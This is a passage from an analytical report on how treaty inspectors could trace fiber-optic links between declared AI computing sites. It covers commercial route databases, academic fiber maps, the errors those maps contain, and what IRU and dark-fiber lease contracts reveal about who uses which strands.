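The easiest source of route data is a file from the carrier. According to INCOMPAS, FiberLocator lets carriers add their networks to its tool for free, whether or not they are customers, and presents this as marketing for them. GeoTel and InfraNav also invite operators to upload their maps. Carriers that take part reach potential fiber buyers, but they choose what to send and can leave out routes that were built for one customer or have no capacity left to sell.

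If a carrier sends no route data, the seller can work from the map on the carrier's website. GeoTel's staff research carriers' networks and digitize the information, according to the company's *Fiber Maps for Telecommunications Geospatial Intelligence*. To trace a map by hand, a technician aligns it with an accurate map at a few recognizable points, such as coastlines or road junctions, and then draws the route. GeoTel notes that carriers usually simplify the maps they publish for marketing. If the published map shows a straight line between two towns joined by both a highway and a railroad, the technician has to guess which one the cable follows, but the finished line may look as exact as one from the carrier's engineers.

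Sellers also use public documents. GeoTel mentions regulatory filings, permits and field research, and InfraNav combines operators' contributions with public information from thousands of sources a year. Permits are especially useful because carriers must apply for them even if they don't want publicity. But reading them takes a lot of work because every county and highway agency keeps its own. GeoTel expects software to extract routes from filings and detect them in aerial images. It claims to have researched and confirmed its routes, but in its public material it doesn't identify the source of any individual line, which a buyer needs to know to judge how far to trust that line.

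Carriers' maps also mix cables they own with cables they rent. Song gives two examples in *Mapping Terrestrial Fibre Optic Networks is Essential for Measuring Internet Resilience*. The African operator Liquid Intelligent Technologies shows a network in Tanzania that consists of capacity leased from the government's national backbone, so anyone comparing the two maps might conclude that Tanzania has two backbones. In Brazil, the regulator's data appear to show nine fiber networks between São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro, but Song thinks there are probably three or four. The other operators rent capacity or dark fiber from the cables' owners.

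Nine lines on a database map could therefore be three cables. But if two carriers' lines match exactly for a hundred miles, one carrier may be the other's tenant, and an inspector has a reason to ask which. Transect's field for the basis of use would show which if the carrier had filled it in.

### Cables that nobody markets

A technology company that lays a cable between two of its own sites has no strands to sell, so it gains nothing by uploading the route to a database or publishing a map. The cable could still appear in a database if the database's seller found the permit or its field researchers noticed the construction.

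There is little evidence that these databases include cables owned by technology companies. GeoTel's *Fiber Lit Buildings*, which describes its dataset of buildings with fiber, says the provider fields help customers assess "private networks" but names none. The dataset also covers buildings, not the routes between them. Meta's place on GeoTel's client list shows only that it buys data. Kaiser concedes that many dark fiber routes are not publicly documented and presents LandGate as the exception, but does not explain how the company found the undocumented ones. None of these sellers' product descriptions names a technology company as the owner of a mapped route.

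Anyone with a subscription to a route database could look for better evidence of whether it includes private cables. Transect's users can filter routes by owner and operator, so an inspector could search for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, and for any subsidiaries that apply for their permits. A match would show that the database includes some private cables. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that it leaves them out, particularly with Transect, whose data come only from the operators of the lines.

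A route map would probably show only the carrier's name for strands leased in that carrier's cable. Liquid's lease in Tanzania became visible because Liquid resells the capacity and so has a reason to advertise it. An AI developer connecting its own sites has no such reason. The map would also stay the same if the developer pulled its own cable through an existing conduit.

An inspector can therefore give more weight to a line on the map than to a gap. A line is fair evidence that a carrier offers fiber on roughly that route, but a gap may mean that there is no fiber, that the fiber's owner never sent a file, or that the cable is private.

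### Coverage outside the United States

An agreement on AI computing would have to cover at least China, and probably Europe and the Gulf states. The commercial databases are much weaker there, and sellers sometimes describe their coverage inconsistently. GeoTel's *Carrier Fiber Routes* advertises insight into fiber "across the United States and globally", but GeoTel elsewhere defines its service area as the United States and Canada, with international data only for submarine cables. FiberLocator calls itself a global platform and refers to demand in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America, but a conference listing, International Telecoms Week's *FiberLocator*, describes the platform's foreign content as "a selection of International fiber maps".

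InfraNav is the only one of the four main products with a large database of land routes outside North America. Its focus on Asia might include China and the Gulf, but InfraNav publishes no separate figures for either, and Europe isn't among its focus regions. It sells its standard products only for countries where it considers its coverage "extensive". An inspector should ask which countries qualify and how many of the main carriers in each have mapped routes, because a map of China without the big state-owned carriers, for example, would be nearly useless.

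European coverage depends on the operator. According to the guide *Terrestrial Fibre Optic Networks*, Open eir, part of Ireland's former state telephone monopoly, publishes its fiber routes, street cabinets, connected buildings and planned connections. Most American carriers give the public less detail. Elsewhere, an inspector may find only a rough map of a national network. Maps of submarine cables are easy to find, but many operators of fiber on land don't publish theirs, according to the Internet Society's *Introducing the Open Fibre Data Standard* (2025).

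Inspectors relying on these products would know much more about the surroundings of American sites than of Chinese ones. American negotiators would probably object and ask for route records from each government. Inspectors would then use the commercial databases to check the official records rather than replace them.

### Free maps

Inspectors could also use free maps, though these are uneven. The website Telecom Ramblings links to carriers' maps of their intercity networks, sorted by region. The United States has separate pages for long-haul and regional networks, Europe has one page, Asia shares a page with Australia and the Pacific, and the Middle East has none of its own. According to the site, the networks may be owned or leased and may consist of fiber, conduit or wavelengths. A line on one of these maps could therefore represent a single channel rented on another company's fiber, and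 the carrier might have no strands there.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, publishes maps that combine national data. Song took his Brazilian example from one of them. ITU's *Fibre Open Data* describes a project the agency leads with the World Bank to encourage open data on African fiber. Anyone can download and reuse the data from a free, openly licensed map of African networks supported by the Network Startup Resource Center, according to Africa Knowledge Platform's *Terrestrial Fibre Status*. These maps are most useful where commercial coverage is thin, but they too include leased lines that operators list as their own.

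The Open Fibre Data Standard is meant to fix that problem by giving regulators and operators a common format for describing fiber networks. Its supporters have commissioned software to identify where several operators share infrastructure. Song reports that regulators and operators at workshops in Kenya and Ghana in 2023 welcomed the format but argued over how much of the data the public should see. Wide adoption would help an inspector only if the operators made their data available.

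GeoTel argues that free maps cover a small part of the network and that their makers rarely verify or update them. It has an interest in this argument, but the warnings on Telecom Ramblings partly support it. Free maps have an advantage as evidence when a carrier publishes them on its own website, because the inspector knows the source of the route and can show the page to another government without a license. However, carriers can take these maps down. Dark Fibre Africa, a South African operator, once offered its map as a Google Earth file and later removed the download, according to *Terrestrial Fibre Optic Networks*. An inspector should save a dated copy of any map that matters and use the paid databases mainly to find carriers whose maps are worth looking for.

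## How accurate and complete the route maps are

GeoTel calls its databases the most accurate and reliable available. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of them, or of any other commercial database of land routes. A tester would need the true routes for comparison, and carriers rarely give them out. For *Nautilus* (2023), a project that matches internet connections to submarine cables, researchers asked nearly a dozen large internet providers for their actual routes. Two replied, but the data was too sensitive for either to share. According to *Disjoint in Name Only* (Sahoo and Acharya, 2026), complete records of the conduits and buildings an internet path runs through are still unavailable outside the carriers.

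The evidence on accuracy therefore comes from maps that researchers and officials made for their own purposes, partly from the same material the sellers use. An inspector with two declared sites should distinguish four errors:

- A missing route is a cable on the ground with no line on the map.
- A line in the wrong position follows, say, the highway when the cable follows the railroad.
- A missing tenant is a company that uses fiber along a correctly drawn route but isn't in the record. Here this includes a company with its own cable in somebody else's conduit.
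- A stale record was right when someone compiled it and has since become wrong.

### How the InterTubes map came about

*InterTubes*, by Durairajan and colleagues, contains the best-documented map, which covers American long-haul fiber. They built it in four steps, facing the same choices as commercial staff who work from public sources.

"InterTubes: A Study of the US Long-haul Fiber-optic Infrastructure" began with nine providers, including AT&T, Verizon, Level 3 and Zayo, whose maps gave the exact geography of their cables. This produced 267 nodes (the cities at the ends of links), 1,258 links (each one provider's connection between two nodes) and 512 conduits.

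The second step was to check these lines against public records and look for providers that shared a route. One federal broadband study listed conduits that Comcast shared with other companies in Colorado. The utility plans for a highway project near Orlando showed Comcast's lines alongside those of a phone company, a power company and a gas company. A line also counted as validated if several providers' lines followed the same path.

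The third step added 11 providers, such as Sprint and CenturyLink, whose maps showed which cities they connected but not where the cables ran. The researchers provisionally placed each of these links along the closest road, railway or other known right-of-way.

Finally, the researchers searched for documents that would confirm or correct the provisional lines. Public IRU agreements helped because they can reveal both a route and the companies on it. To find the route of Sprint's link between Los Angeles and San Francisco, the researchers searched the web for the two cities, "fiber iru" and the names of AT&T and Sprint. They found a document on the US Tax Court's website showing that the two companies shared the route with others, including Level 3 and Verizon. It also showed CenturyLink and Verizon in shared conduits on several other routes, such as Denver to El Paso. A single deal can also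 show that a company uses many routes. A news article reported that Comcast was using 19,000 miles of Level 3's fiber, and the article's map highlighted the stretch between Ocala and Gainesville, where the researchers had already placed Cox based on a lease. They concluded that Comcast was in that conduit too.

The finished map has 273 nodes, 2,411 links and 542 conduits. The 11 providers without exact maps account for 1,153 of the links, almost half, but they added only 30 of the conduits, because nearly all their links were placed in conduits already on the map. This may well be accurate, since there are few practical cable routes between any two cities. But the method also makes this result more likely, because it places a link with no known geography along the nearest right-of-way, where another provider probably already has a cable.

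Durairajan and colleagues say the map is incomplete, even after they had gone through hundreds of documents. According to Route Fifty's *Internet map shines a light on capacity and security* (2015), David Wetherall of Google and the University of Washington, who reviewed the paper, found it "not convincing" as an assessment of the risks of shared infrastructure because it covered only the conduits between cities and left out wireless and satellite links. That criticism matters less to an inspector who wants to know which companies have fiber along a highway than to someone estimating how the internet would survive a disaster.

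### What commercial services offered in 2015

Durairajan and colleagues also examined the commercial services of the time, citing FiberLocator as an example. These services typically had maps of only five to seven national providers, and the researchers couldn't establish where the data came from or how reliable it was. They thought that, at best, customers were paying for a convenient form of information already in public records.

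The researchers compared the commercial maps with their own only by eye. The maps agreed, which they took as a hint that everyone was using the same evidence. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that any of the maps is accurate, since a mistake in a carrier's published map would appear in every map copied from it.

Sellers report that their coverage has since grown from a handful of providers to hundreds or thousands. But the only comparison between commercial maps and an independent one is more than 11 years old, covers only long-haul routes and includes no measurements. A buyer could improve on it with little effort by looking for the permit or contract behind a few dozen routes in a current database.

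### Missing tenants

On the InterTubes map, at least two of the 20 providers use 89.67% of the conduits, at least three use 63.28%, and at least four use 53.50%. More than 17 providers share each of 12 conduits. The most shared conduits, with 19 providers each, include those from Phoenix to Tucson, Salt Lake City to Denver, and Philadelphia to New York.

These figures may overstate how often companies share a conduit. Durairajan and colleagues inferred sharing from lines that followed the same right-of-way, and they note that such cables could be in adjacent conduits. But the figures also miss some sharing, because the map covers only 20 providers and many more companies use fiber.

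To find other companies in the conduit, the researchers used traceroute, a program that lists the routers a message passes through on the internet. Router names often indicate the owner and city. From 4.9 million traceroutes collected in early 2014, the researchers inferred that 13 more companies were using the conduit between Portland and Seattle, in addition to the 18 on the map. The map therefore showed 18 of 31 companies, or 58%, on a busy and well-documented route. At least 11 of the 13 must have come from outside the 20 providers in the study. Some of the 13 may have had no strands of their own and bought capacity on another company's lit strands instead, and router names don't show the difference.

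Traceroute is unlikely to reveal the tenant an inspector is looking for. It only detects networks that carry its test messages, and a private link between two AI sites would carry no messages from outsiders. Even on public networks, it doesn't show the physical path, as *The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* (2025) points out, and it misses the routers inside private links. In *A hop away from everywhere*, Carisimo, Barford and colleagues (2023) found routers in São Paulo and Tokyo that appeared to be directly connected. No submarine cable runs directly between South America and Asia, so the apparent direct link must consist of several cables joined end to end.

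Simultaneous outages might also reveal which companies share a conduit. If an excavator cuts the conduit, every company with fiber in it should lose its connections at about the same moment, and public archives record when networks withdraw their routes. Sahoo and Acharya tested this idea on five documented incidents from 2024, including cable damage in the Red Sea and the Baltic. They picked 12 cases in which outside evidence suggested that two groups of networks depended on the damaged infrastructure. In none of the 12 did both groups' withdrawals spike in the same minute. When the researchers randomly shifted the timing of one group's withdrawals, same-minute coincidences appeared in 44% of the trials, so even a match would have meant little. They think a test of longer episodes might do better, but they haven't run one.

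Round-trip times can reveal gaps in a route map because signals can't travel faster than light. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues, 2018) compared the round-trip times that AT&T publishes for 259 pairs of cities with the time light would take to travel there and back along the shortest path through the conduits that the InterTubes map assigns to AT&T. For seven pairs, the published time was shorter, so AT&T must have been using a route that the map doesn't assign to it.

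Chicago to Indianapolis is one of the seven. The shortest path on AT&T's mapped links is 577 miles, which takes at least 9.1 milliseconds for the round trip, but AT&T's published time was 5 milliseconds. The map also shows a direct 201-mile conduit between the two cities, with a round trip of about 3.2 milliseconds, but doesn't list AT&T as a user. AT&T probably uses that conduit, though it could instead have a cable along another road that isn't on the map.

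Seven pairs out of 259 is a minimum, because the method detects an omission only if it makes the published time physically impossible. Bozkurt and colleagues found another sign that omissions are more common than that. If each provider could use only the links the map assigns to it, eight of the 20 providers' networks would be split into disconnected pieces.

An inspector could run the same check on a commercial map wherever a carrier publishes its delays. Only a delay too short for the mapped route would prove the map wrong, because a longer one has many innocent causes. Cables are longer than the conduits that hold them, by about 6% on Spread Networks' Chicago to New York line. Hibernia, another operator, added 440 km of fiber to a New York to London route so that it could sell a slower service at a lower price.

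### Missing routes

For some links on the InterTubes map, only the endpoints are known. When Bozkurt and colleagues obtained the conduit lengths from the map's makers, 31 of the 540 links, or about 6%, had only a straight-line distance. Nearly all of these are long, and most run east to west. They make up 33% of the total distance on the map, and their true share must be higher because real cables bend. Bozkurt and colleagues give the total distance in "fiber miles", but they count route miles, not miles of strand.

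These 31 links probably run through conduits already on the map, but too many combinations are possible to tell which. None of the links with a known path is longer than 1,000 km (about 620 miles). For two sites as far apart as Microsoft's in Wisconsin and Atlanta, an inspector might therefore know that a carrier connects the two regions without knowing which roads its cable follows.

Fiber inside cities is harder to map, and the most useful count of what a map leaves out comes from an antitrust review. In 2005, the US Justice Department mapped competing carriers' fiber in 19 metropolitan areas as part of its review of two telephone mergers, SBC with AT&T and Verizon with MCI. Its staff combined GIS files supplied by several carriers, including AT&T and MCI, rather than using a commercial database.

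The public copy of the Department of Justice's *Tab 7, Overlapping CLEC Fiber Maps* blacks out the carriers' names for confidentiality but still shows how many there are in each city. (A CLEC is a company that competes with the established local telephone company.) The document has three lists, the first of which covers the carriers on the maps. The second covers carriers that had reported at least 10 route miles of fiber to the department in each city listed but whose networks aren't on the maps. The third covers carriers that appeared, from websites and other public sources, to have fiber, though the department couldn't determine how much.

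| City | On the map | Known fiber, not on the map | Apparent fiber | Share on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| San Francisco | 6 | 5 | 2 | 46% |
| Washington–Baltimore | 7 | 5 | 3 | 47% |
| New York | 8 | 4 | 3 | 53% |
| Chicago | 8 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Detroit | 5 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| All 19 cities | 99 | 43 | 31 | 57% |

The totals count a carrier once for each city, so a company with fiber in five cities counts five times. Of the 173 entries, 99 (57%) are on the maps, or 70% if the 31 uncertain entries are excluded. Either way, a government department with the carriers' own files had no usable map for a large share of the companies it knew about. The lists also leave out SBC and Verizon in their home territories, where they were the established local companies and presumably had a great deal of fiber.

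GeoTel's coverage could be higher than 57%, because a commercial seller can draw a line from a published picture, which the department apparently didn't do, and GeoTel has had more than 20 years to fill gaps. It could also be lower, because the department received files that carriers don't normally publish. The 57% is a share of companies, so it doesn't measure how many miles are missing, and a carrier that isn't on the map may have its cable in the same conduit as one that is.

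In 2020, Mani, Hall and colleagues published *Characteristics of Metro Fiber Deployments in the US*, the largest academic study of fiber inside cities. They assembled 204 maps, mostly from providers' own websites. Where a map was only a picture, they copied it by hand into GIS software and checked the copy against the original. The maps cover 368 of the 381 metropolitan areas in the 48 contiguous states and show about 505,000 miles of route from 72 providers. That is less than a tenth of the 5.7 million miles GeoTel claims, though Mani and colleagues removed duplicate lines and GeoTel probably doesn't. Mani and colleagues don't claim to have found all the fiber, and they point out that no objective record of the total exists.

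The study's results show how much a map depends on which carriers publish their routes. The study has 21,895 route miles in the Philadelphia area and 2,046 in the Boston area, although Philadelphia has only about a quarter more people. It attributes such contrasts mainly to real differences between cities, but allows that some may be artifacts of its sources. The Justice Department's lists support the idea of an artifact in this case, since they have 11 competing carriers in Boston and 13 in Philadelphia. The lists are 15 years older than the study and don't measure mileage, but a tenfold gap in fiber between two cities with nearly the same number of competitors seems unlikely, so Boston's carriers may have published less.

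Route maps are also incomplete outside the United States. *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model* (2026) could find no network map for TPG, which has the second-highest market share in Australia. It also had no data on exactly where the other providers' cables ran, so it assigned the links to major roads and railways.

### Lines in the wrong place

The nearest road is usually a good guess for a cable's route. Durairajan and colleagues found that most long-haul conduits follow roads and some follow railways, and Mani and colleagues found that nearly all the metro fiber in their maps runs along roads. But Level 3's line from Anaheim to Las Vegas follows a fuel pipeline, and so does much of its line from Houston to Atlanta, judging by a visual comparison with pipeline maps. Guessing from the city names alone would have put both lines in the wrong place.

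One fiber provider told Bozkurt and colleagues that published maps contain deliberately false "mock" routes, made from Google Maps driving directions, to keep competitors from learning the real ones. The researchers knew of no case in which a mock route's length differed greatly from the true conduit's, but a mock route can follow the wrong road and still have about the right length.

Some of the usual ways of checking a map can miss mock routes. GeoTel says its quality checks make its data line up with street maps and aerial images, but a mock route drawn from driving directions would also line up with the streets. It would follow a known right-of-way too, which Durairajan and colleagues treated as a form of validation. If two carriers used driving directions, their lines could match exactly for a hundred miles, and an inspector might wrongly conclude that one was leasing from the other.

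Bozkurt and colleagues came closest to testing the InterTubes map against real routes. They had the detailed routes of a backbone operated by Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies, and compared the lengths of its links with those on the map. The two lengths were within 10% of each other for half of the links that appeared in both and had a provider in common. For a small number, Akamai's conduit was up to 300 km (about 190 miles) longer.

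Researchers compared the InterTubes map with a file of routes that Zayo publishes on its website, which covers about 70,000 miles of long-haul fiber and 36,000 miles of metro fiber, some of it leased from other companies. In the median case, the shortest path they could trace through Zayo's file was 8% longer than the InterTubes length. Some differences were much larger. The InterTubes map gives 252 miles for Atlanta to Nashville, while Zayo's file gives 384. Between Reno and Salt Lake City, Zayo has three routes of 523, 572 and 633 miles, and the InterTubes map has one of 506. An inspector couldn't tell from that single line which of Zayo's three routes a cable followed.

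It is also hard to establish an unbroken path from Zayo's file, which consists of about 142,000 short segments whose ends almost never meet exactly. The researchers had to assume that two segments joined if their ends were close together, often within tens of meters but occasionally within a few hundred. This assumption does no harm when estimating the distance between two cities, but it matters a great deal when determining whether a cable turns off the highway and enters a particular building.

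Even when a map shows a fiber route correctly, traffic may not follow it. CenturyLink's fiber map showed a 413-mile link between Boise and Portland, on which a round trip should take 6.5 milliseconds, but messages took 13.5. CenturyLink's map of the circuits running over its fiber showed no direct circuit between the two cities. Both were connected to a town near Seattle, a detour about 65% longer than the direct route, which would explain part of the delay. CenturyLink later removed the circuit map from the page where it had been posted.

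Finding a buried cable's true position takes fieldwork. *Buried Fiber-Optic Geolocalization with Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (2026) explains that electromagnetic detectors and ground-penetrating radar often can't locate fiber reliably, because the fiber and its casing usually conduct no electricity. The paper describes a method that uses the fiber itself as a row of vibration sensors. A vehicle whose position is known drives along the road, and the vibrations it causes along the fiber show where the cable lies, to within a meter under realistic conditions. This could trace a cable out of a declared site, but someone has to connect equipment to one of its strands, so the inspector would need the cooperation of whoever controls that strand.

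### Records out of date

An old map can still be right about where the conduits are, which is why Durairajan and colleagues used some that were several years old, but the company names on it go out of date sooner. By 2015, three of the five companies that an old record listed with cable along the California coast had new owners. CenturyLink owned Qwest, Verizon owned MCI and Level 3 owned WilTel. By 2018, CenturyLink had also bought Level 3, so the five names would have meant four companies, with CenturyLink owning both the Qwest and WilTel cables.

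New fiber along an existing route, like most of what Zayo announced in April 2026, does not change the line on the map. Entirely new routes appear only after the seller's next update, and building is fastest where AI companies are most active. The Fiber Broadband Association expects new hyperscale data centers (the very large ones that cloud companies use) in the United States to reach 225 a year by 2032.

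### Which error matters most

For an inspector with two declared sites, the missing tenant is usually the most serious of the four. The ten or so fiber pairs that two sites of 90,000 chips need could be in a cable that every map has shown correctly for years, and the inspector would still have no sign of the developer. The Portland to Seattle count suggests that on a busy long-haul road even a careful map may list little more than half of the users. Better surveying wouldn't help, because the tenant's identity is in a contract.

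A wrong position is usually the least serious error, as long as the line connects the right towns. It matters more at the site itself, where an error of a few hundred meters can determine whether the cable appears to enter the building or only pass the fence. Stale records are moderately serious, because an old map won't show that a carrier has just added a large cable, though the carrier may have announced it.

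Where there is little fiber, a missing route becomes a bigger concern than a missing tenant. The InterTubes map is almost empty in the upper plains and around the Four Corners, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet. A developer with a site in a place like that might find no spare strands to rent and have to build its own cable, the kind commercial databases are least likely to include. An inspector there should check construction permits and the roadside before relying on a blank area of the map.

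## What dark fiber leases and IRU contracts say, and what becomes public

Private contracts between a cable's owner and its tenants specify who gets which strands, and most are never made public. The few public ones show how much an inspector could learn from a copy and which parts the companies prefer to hide.

One of the fullest examples is an IRU that Qwest, a carrier then building a national network, granted to the telephone company GTE on May 2, 1997. Qwest filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but left out the passages it wanted to keep confidential. The public copy is available as FindLaw's *Indefeasible Right to Use Agreement* (2015).

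### The strands and the route

GTE gets the exclusive use of 24 dark strands along the whole network. It also gets a shared right to the conduit and land rights that the strands depend on, but no electronics. Qwest has to identify which strands in the cable are GTE's. The 24 strands make 12 pairs, slightly more than the ten that two sites of 90,000 chips would need.

The contract divides the network into city-to-city segments, and the public copy lists their lengths and delivery dates in full. For example, Chicago to Detroit is 305 miles and Portland to Seattle is 182 miles, and both were due on January 31, 1998. The segments add up to 12,766 route miles, or about 306,000 fiber miles for GTE's 24 strands. Another list names about 90 cities that the segments end in or must pass through.

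The public copy of the contract shows that GTE has strands between Denver and El Paso, but not which road they follow. Qwest withheld 168 pages of detailed maps, which GTE had and could rely on. In the cities the maps covered, Qwest could not move the line by more than 1,200 feet without GTE's approval.

Even so, the public list can support other evidence. The *InterTubes* map shows CenturyLink, which by then owned Qwest, sharing a conduit from Denver to El Paso with Verizon, which had absorbed GTE. The 1997 contract is consistent with that finding.

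### The paperwork of construction

An IRU on an unbuilt route produces many records. Under its IRU with GTE, Qwest had to send GTE a progress report every two weeks, and GTE could inspect the work. GTE paid for each segment in six installments: at signing, when construction began, when the conduit was installed, when the cable was installed, when the strands were joined, and when GTE accepted the result. The public copy of the contract omits the size of each installment.

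Acceptance is a formal procedure. Qwest tested the strands span by span and gave GTE five days' notice so GTE could watch. When a whole segment passed, Qwest sent a written notice, and GTE had 30 days to accept or reject the segment, with silence counting as acceptance. If Qwest failed twice to fix a fault, GTE could repair it at Qwest's expense.

Unlike route maps, the test records would show whether a strand connects two equipment sites, because technicians check that each strand runs unbroken from one site to the next and that nobody has crossed two strands at a joint.

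Within 90 days of acceptance, Qwest also had to hand over as-built drawings, which show the cable as crews laid it. They mark the line's position relative to permanent landmarks, every joint and manhole, and the strands assigned to each party. In cities the scale is one inch to 200 feet or finer. An inspector allowed to see only one document from an IRU should probably ask for these drawings, because they combine the route, the strands and the points where the cable enters buildings.

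### Payment, term and ownership

GTE paid a fee per mile, but the public copy of the contract omits the rate. GTE's right to use a segment began once it had accepted the segment and paid in full. From then on the right was indefeasible, meaning Qwest could not terminate it even if GTE broke some other term of the contract.

GTE's right has no fixed term and lasts until GTE reasonably decides that the strands have reached the end of their economically useful life. After a minimum period, whose length Qwest kept confidential, if GTE leaves the strands in a segment unused for 30 days in a row, Qwest can ask it to acknowledge that it has abandoned them, and GTE could then lose the segment. Qwest evidently expected to be able to tell whether the strands were in use.

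Qwest keeps legal title to the whole cable, including GTE's strands, but both companies agreed to treat GTE as the owner of those strands in their accounts and tax returns. The contract also covers cases where tax authorities assess each company separately, so a local tax office might list GTE as the owner of property inside a cable that maps label as Qwest's.

### What the owner learns about its tenant

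GTE could put any equipment on its strands that was safe and didn't disturb other users. Qwest still learned about each connection between GTE's network and the strands, because only Qwest could make the connection and GTE had to request it at least 90 days ahead. Qwest also knew where GTE's equipment was, since it sat in buildings about every 60 miles, in the same places as Qwest's own. GTE paid a share of the power bill there in proportion to its floor space, so the bill would not show how heavily GTE used the equipment.

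Qwest also agreed to maintain and repair the cable to specifications in a separate exhibit. If someone with legal authority forced Qwest to move the cable, GTE had to pay part of the cost, and part of its share depended on how many companies held rights in the cable, including other IRU holders and long-term lessees. Qwest would have needed a list of these companies to calculate GTE's share. An inspector could ask a cable's owner for such a list to learn who uses the cable.

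The company named on the list may not be the one using the strands. For a period after accepting the last segment, GTE could not sell, lease or lend its dark strands to outsiders without Qwest's consent, which Qwest could refuse for any reason. The public copy omits the length of that period. Afterwards Qwest could object only on reasonable grounds. The contract made exceptions for GTE's affiliates and for a company that bought GTE, and GTE had to tell Qwest who the new holder was.

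GTE could also light the strands and sell capacity on them. During the restricted period it could not sell resellers more than OC-12, an old standard speed of about 622 megabits per second. These limits protected Qwest's own sales and kept the chain of tenants short, so an inspector would want to know when such limits expire.

The confidentiality article covers the contract and every draft of it, and bars either company from issuing a press release about the deal without the other's approval. Either company may make disclosures that a law, court or government rule requires, provided it informs the other. If a country turned an AI agreement into domestic law, a carrier with a contract like this one could show the contract to inspectors without breaching it.

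### How a lease differs

A dark fiber lease is shorter than an IRU, often with options to renew, and the tenant pays over the term of the lease. An IRU customer often pays half the fee at signing and half at acceptance, plus a yearly maintenance charge, according to a guide in National Law Review. The Illinois Century Network (ICN), which is publicly owned, offers the same strands under either arrangement. According to ICN's *Dark Fiber*, a customer can make one payment for 20 years, plus a yearly maintenance charge, or pay monthly for at least three years with maintenance included.

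Published prices suggest that a secret link would be cheap. The Vermont Department of Public Service lists monthly rates that fall with contract length and order size, from $27 per strand mile for a small three-year order to $9 for more than 1,000 strand miles over 15 years or longer. In Illinois, Kane County (2025) charges $2,546 per mile for one fiber pair over four years, or about $26.50 per strand mile a month. Maintenance and administration cost extra.

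Suppose the developer in the invented case leases ten pairs along the 60-mile highway for five years. That is 1,200 strand miles. At Vermont's rate of $14 per strand mile per month, the developer would pay $16,800 a month, or about $200,000 a year. The 180,000 chips at the two sites would cost roughly $5.6 billion at the 2025 price in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A commercial carrier might charge several times Vermont's rate, and the developer would also have to buy optical equipment, but the rent would still be too small to stand out in either company's accounts.

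Leases often give the owner more control than IRUs do. Cabarrus County, North Carolina, published the terms of a Time Warner Cable dark fiber service among its official papers. The table compares those terms with the IRU's.

| Term | Qwest's IRU to GTE | Time Warner Cable's lease terms |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the strands | 120 days' notice, GTE's approval, at Qwest's expense | At the owner's sole discretion |
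| Passing the strands to others | Restricted for a period, then with reasonable consent | Forbidden during and after the term |
| If the owner loses its right to the land | The IRU on that segment ends, if Qwest has met its obligations | Both sides seek an alternative and share the cost, and the order ends if they find none |
| If the cable has to move | GTE pays a share | The customer pays a share, based on its number of strands |

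Under the lease, the owner could move the tenant to other strands in the cable without asking, so an inspector who had identified the tenant's strands on one visit might return a year later and find a different company's signals on them. Under the IRU, any change would leave a written notice and an approval. The ban on subleasing helps the inspector, because the customer named in the order ought to be the user.

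Lide warns that a contract called an IRU may in substance be a lease, and vice versa. Rather than rely on the label, the inspector should look at the term, the timing of payments and the substitution clause.

### Why there is usually no public filing

Telephone companies used to file tariffs, which are public schedules of prices and terms open to any customer. If carriers had to file tariffs for dark fiber, an inspector could at least look up what was for sale, but they usually don't have to because of a legal distinction between common and private carriage.

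A common carrier offers its service to the public without picking its customers. *Is Dark Fiber a Regulated Service?*, a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, can regulate dark fiber only if the provider is a common carrier. A provider that decides whom to deal with, when and on what terms is a private carrier, outside the FCC's jurisdiction and usually the states' as well. Most big fiber deals fit the description of private carriage, since the companies negotiate each one separately.

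Whether a provider is a common carrier depends on the facts of each case. A provider looks more like one if it advertises dark fiber to the general public, keeps none for itself, signs short contracts, has high customer turnover or uses the same agreement for every customer. A carrier that sold standard three-year leases through a website would face more risk of regulation than one that negotiated a 20-year IRU with a cloud company.

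Lide's view that a dark fiber lease isn't, in practice, a telecommunications service leads to nearly the same result, although the FCC has wavered. In 1993 it treated dark fiber leasing as a form of "wire communication" that it could regulate. In 2008 it said it had not settled the classification, and in 2010 it said the question was still open while allowing schools and libraries to spend federal subsidies on dark fiber. It also excludes dark fiber revenue when it calculates what carriers owe its subsidy fund, which Lide counts in favor of his view. His account ends in 2016. Whichever argument is right, an inspector is unlikely to find a negotiated dark fiber contract in the FCC's files.

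In 2019 Britain's regulator, Ofcom, ordered Openreach, the country's dominant network owner, to offer dark fiber between some of its exchanges on regulated terms. A rule like this makes the price and the list of eligible places public, but the customers' names remain private.

### Where the terms become public

The Qwest contract became public because US securities rules require listed companies to file contracts that are material to their business and outside its ordinary course. Qwest was small at the time, and the GTE deal covered almost its whole planned network. Qwest also filed an IRU for WorldCom dated February 26, 1996, available as FindLaw's *Indefeasible Right of Use Agreement* (2015). WorldCom got 24 strands on routes including Dallas to Houston and Denver to El Paso, and in return Qwest received the use of a conduit, among other things.

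Qwest again removed the price per route mile and part of an article's title. But the public text gives the street address of WorldCom's equipment site in San Francisco, and it describes two extra strands in Portland that run from another WorldCom site towards a named railroad yard. Companies seem to have worried most about prices and detailed maps, so smaller clues to the end points can remain public.

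The deal that most concerns an inspector probably wouldn't appear in securities filings. A lease worth $200,000 a year isn't material to any large carrier or AI company, and even a billion-dollar contract may be ordinary business for a cloud company. Since 2019, companies have also been able to leave immaterial confidential terms out of an exhibit without applying to the SEC first. An inspector has the best chance of finding such a deal in the filings of a small carrier that depends on one big customer.

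Public bodies disclose much more, whether they own the fiber or rent it. Rochelle Municipal Utilities (2022), in Illinois, included a dark fiber license in its papers for a meeting. The papers include the name of the company that would use the strands, Illinois Fiber Ventures. An inspector would then have to find out who owned that company and whether it had customers of its own. Kane County's price list shows the 13 segments on which the county licenses strands, which would help an inspector work out where a developer could have rented fiber.

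The State of Illinois disclosed more about one of its own purchases than any AI company has about a long-haul deal. HigherGov's *SEFS IRU Dark Fiber*, a repost of a state notice, names the supplier, Stratus Networks, and describes two segments, each with two fiber pairs. Both start at the Zeke Giorgi Center at 200 South Wyman Street in Rockford, with one running north and the other south. If an AI developer's site is on land owned by a state university or public utility, an inspector should check the owner's procurement notices for similar details.

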